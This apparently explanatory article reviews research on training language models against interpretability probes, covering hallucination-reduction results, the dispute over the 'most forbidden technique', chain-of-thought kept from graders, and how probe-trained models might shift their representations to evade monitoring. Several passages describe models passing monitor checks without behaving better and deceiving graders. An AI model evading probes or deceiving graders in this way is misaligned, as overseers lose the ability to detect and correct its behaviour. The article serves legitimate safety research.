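The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent. The trained model making fewer false claims in the first place accounted for 10 percentage points of this. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections and retractions resolving the claims they addressed. The best result also required the model to write 32 versions of each correction, with the probes used to choose among them.

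Most of the improvement therefore depended on running the probes while the model was in use. When the trained system did not insert corrections as the model wrote, it reduced hallucinations by 31 per cent, about as much as the untrained model did with monitoring probes and inserted corrections. Training clearly helped, since the full system did much better than either, but the 58 per cent reduction does not measure how much the model's own behaviour changed.

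Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports that the reward kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probes could still detect hallucinations from the trained model's own activations. This is useful evidence because the trained model had drifted from the one the probes were fitted on. But Goodfire has an interest in the method's success, and hallucination may be an unusually favourable case. A model that can often detect its own uncertainty can earn the reward by expressing it, without losing reward from other parts of training.

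### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

Other studies have found that models can learn to pass a monitor's checks without behaving any better. Because of this possibility, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should train a model only on its final outputs, and never on what interpretability tools show about how it produced them. He called training on the tools' results "the most forbidden technique". Such training rewards the model for not triggering the tool. If the tool then stops working, the developer can no longer tell that the behaviour continues.

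The case for the rule is strongest if interpretability is meant to be a held-out test. Machine-learning researchers keep some data out of training because a model's score on its training data may only show that it has adapted to those data. Similarly, a developer could train on behaviour and reserve the model's internals for checking whether the good behaviour is genuine. If probes were used in training, a clean probe result might mean either that the problem is gone or that the probe no longer detects it.

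Some developers already treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), like this. OpenAI stated in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that it doesn't show this reasoning to the automated graders that score its models during training. Keeping to this practice can be difficult. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses cases in which OpenAI accidentally showed graders the CoT while training recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

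Defenders of training on internals reply that "interpretability" covers many tools, and that using one of them doesn't compromise all the others. Goodfire accepts that such training is in tension with using interpretability as a test, and proposes using different tools for each. Developers could use probes or sparse autoencoders during training, where tools run constantly and so must take little compute. They could keep slower and more powerful methods, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, for a thorough examination before release.

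This division helps only if the two sets of tools fail in different ways. If both assume that concepts have directions, a change that hides a concept from one may also hide it from the other. Goodfire acknowledges that shared assumptions limit the tools' independence, and that the proposal hasn't been tested enough to use on the most advanced models. Held-out linear probes are a weak version of the same idea. They can show that a model hasn't merely adapted to one probe's weights, but they share almost every other assumption with the probes used in training.

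Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has defended research on these methods without claiming that developers should already use them. Everything developers train on, including a model's outputs, is a proxy for what they want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Some goals may even be easier to specify with internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it recognises a test. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final test, so weakening it may do less harm than the rule implies.

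The best objection to this defence is that companies may adopt a method that seems to remove bad behaviour unless someone has already shown that it damages monitoring. Research that makes the method more effective could then lead companies to adopt it before anyone has studied its side effects. Nanda expected leading companies to find it troublesome to add probes to their training systems, which would reduce this danger in the near term. Others replied that a probe needs very little computing power and that an engineer could add one in days. The objection is a reason to publish tests of monitoring alongside any gains in behaviour, as was done with the harmfulness experiments. It is a weaker reason not to study the question at all, since measuring the damage from training requires some experiments.

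Nanda worries about updating probes repeatedly during training. A frozen probe rewards a model for changing its activations along one direction, and a developer can usually refit the probe afterwards. If the developer keeps refitting the probe during training, changing one direction no longer evades it, so continued training may eventually favour representations that no linear probe can read, which would be worse than losing one probe.

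The evidence is limited but mostly reassuring. After training with updated probes, refitted probes worked almost as well as before, but the training lasted only 30 to 50 steps. When the researchers fitted new probes from scratch at every step, harmfulness became harder to decode in some later layers. It could still be decoded from the best layer, so monitoring was still possible, but this is the kind of change that Nanda's argument predicts. Longer training runs, with measurements at every layer, would be a much better test. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also leaves open whether its results would hold under stronger optimisation.

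### How much of the behaviour a tool captures

Another view is that whether training on a tool is safe depends on how much of the thinking behind a behaviour the tool captures. If the model can easily represent what the tool measures in another way, training will tend to change the representation rather than the behaviour. Changing the behaviour may be easier when the model can't alter what the tool measures without damaging its ability to reason.

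A probe used as a training signal doesn't have to be impossible to evade, as long as evading it raises the rest of the model's loss more than changing the behaviour does. Suppose training can lower a probe penalty of 1 either by changing the model's behaviour, which raises the rest of the loss by 0.2, or by changing how the model represents that behaviour, which raises it by 0.01. Training is likely to find the second option if it can reach both. If the developer updates the probe so that changing the representation raises the rest of the loss by 0.5, changing the behaviour becomes the better option.

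This comparison fits the experiments reasonably well. In the toxicity fine-tuning, B was high because the rest of the loss rewarded the model for imitating toxic comments, and the probe term achieved little. In the harmfulness experiments, R was low with a frozen probe because a shared shift in the activations was enough to satisfy it. Updating the probe raised R, while B stayed low because little else in the loss rewarded harmful answers. B was also low in the hallucination training, and reading the activations of a fixed model removed one easy way to satisfy the probe. None of the researchers measured B or R, so this is an interpretation of their results.

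The comparison is less encouraging for the behaviours that worry safety researchers most. Deceiving a grader may help a model on many tasks, which would make B high, and a more capable model may find more ways to represent the same plan, which could make R low. A linear probe also detects only one way of representing a concept, so its score can change while the concept remains important to the model. Training a model to represent more concepts as directions would make such probes easier to fit, but it wouldn't by itself make them harder to evade. The model would also have to need the direction for its own computations, so that moving the concept elsewhere would worsen its performance.
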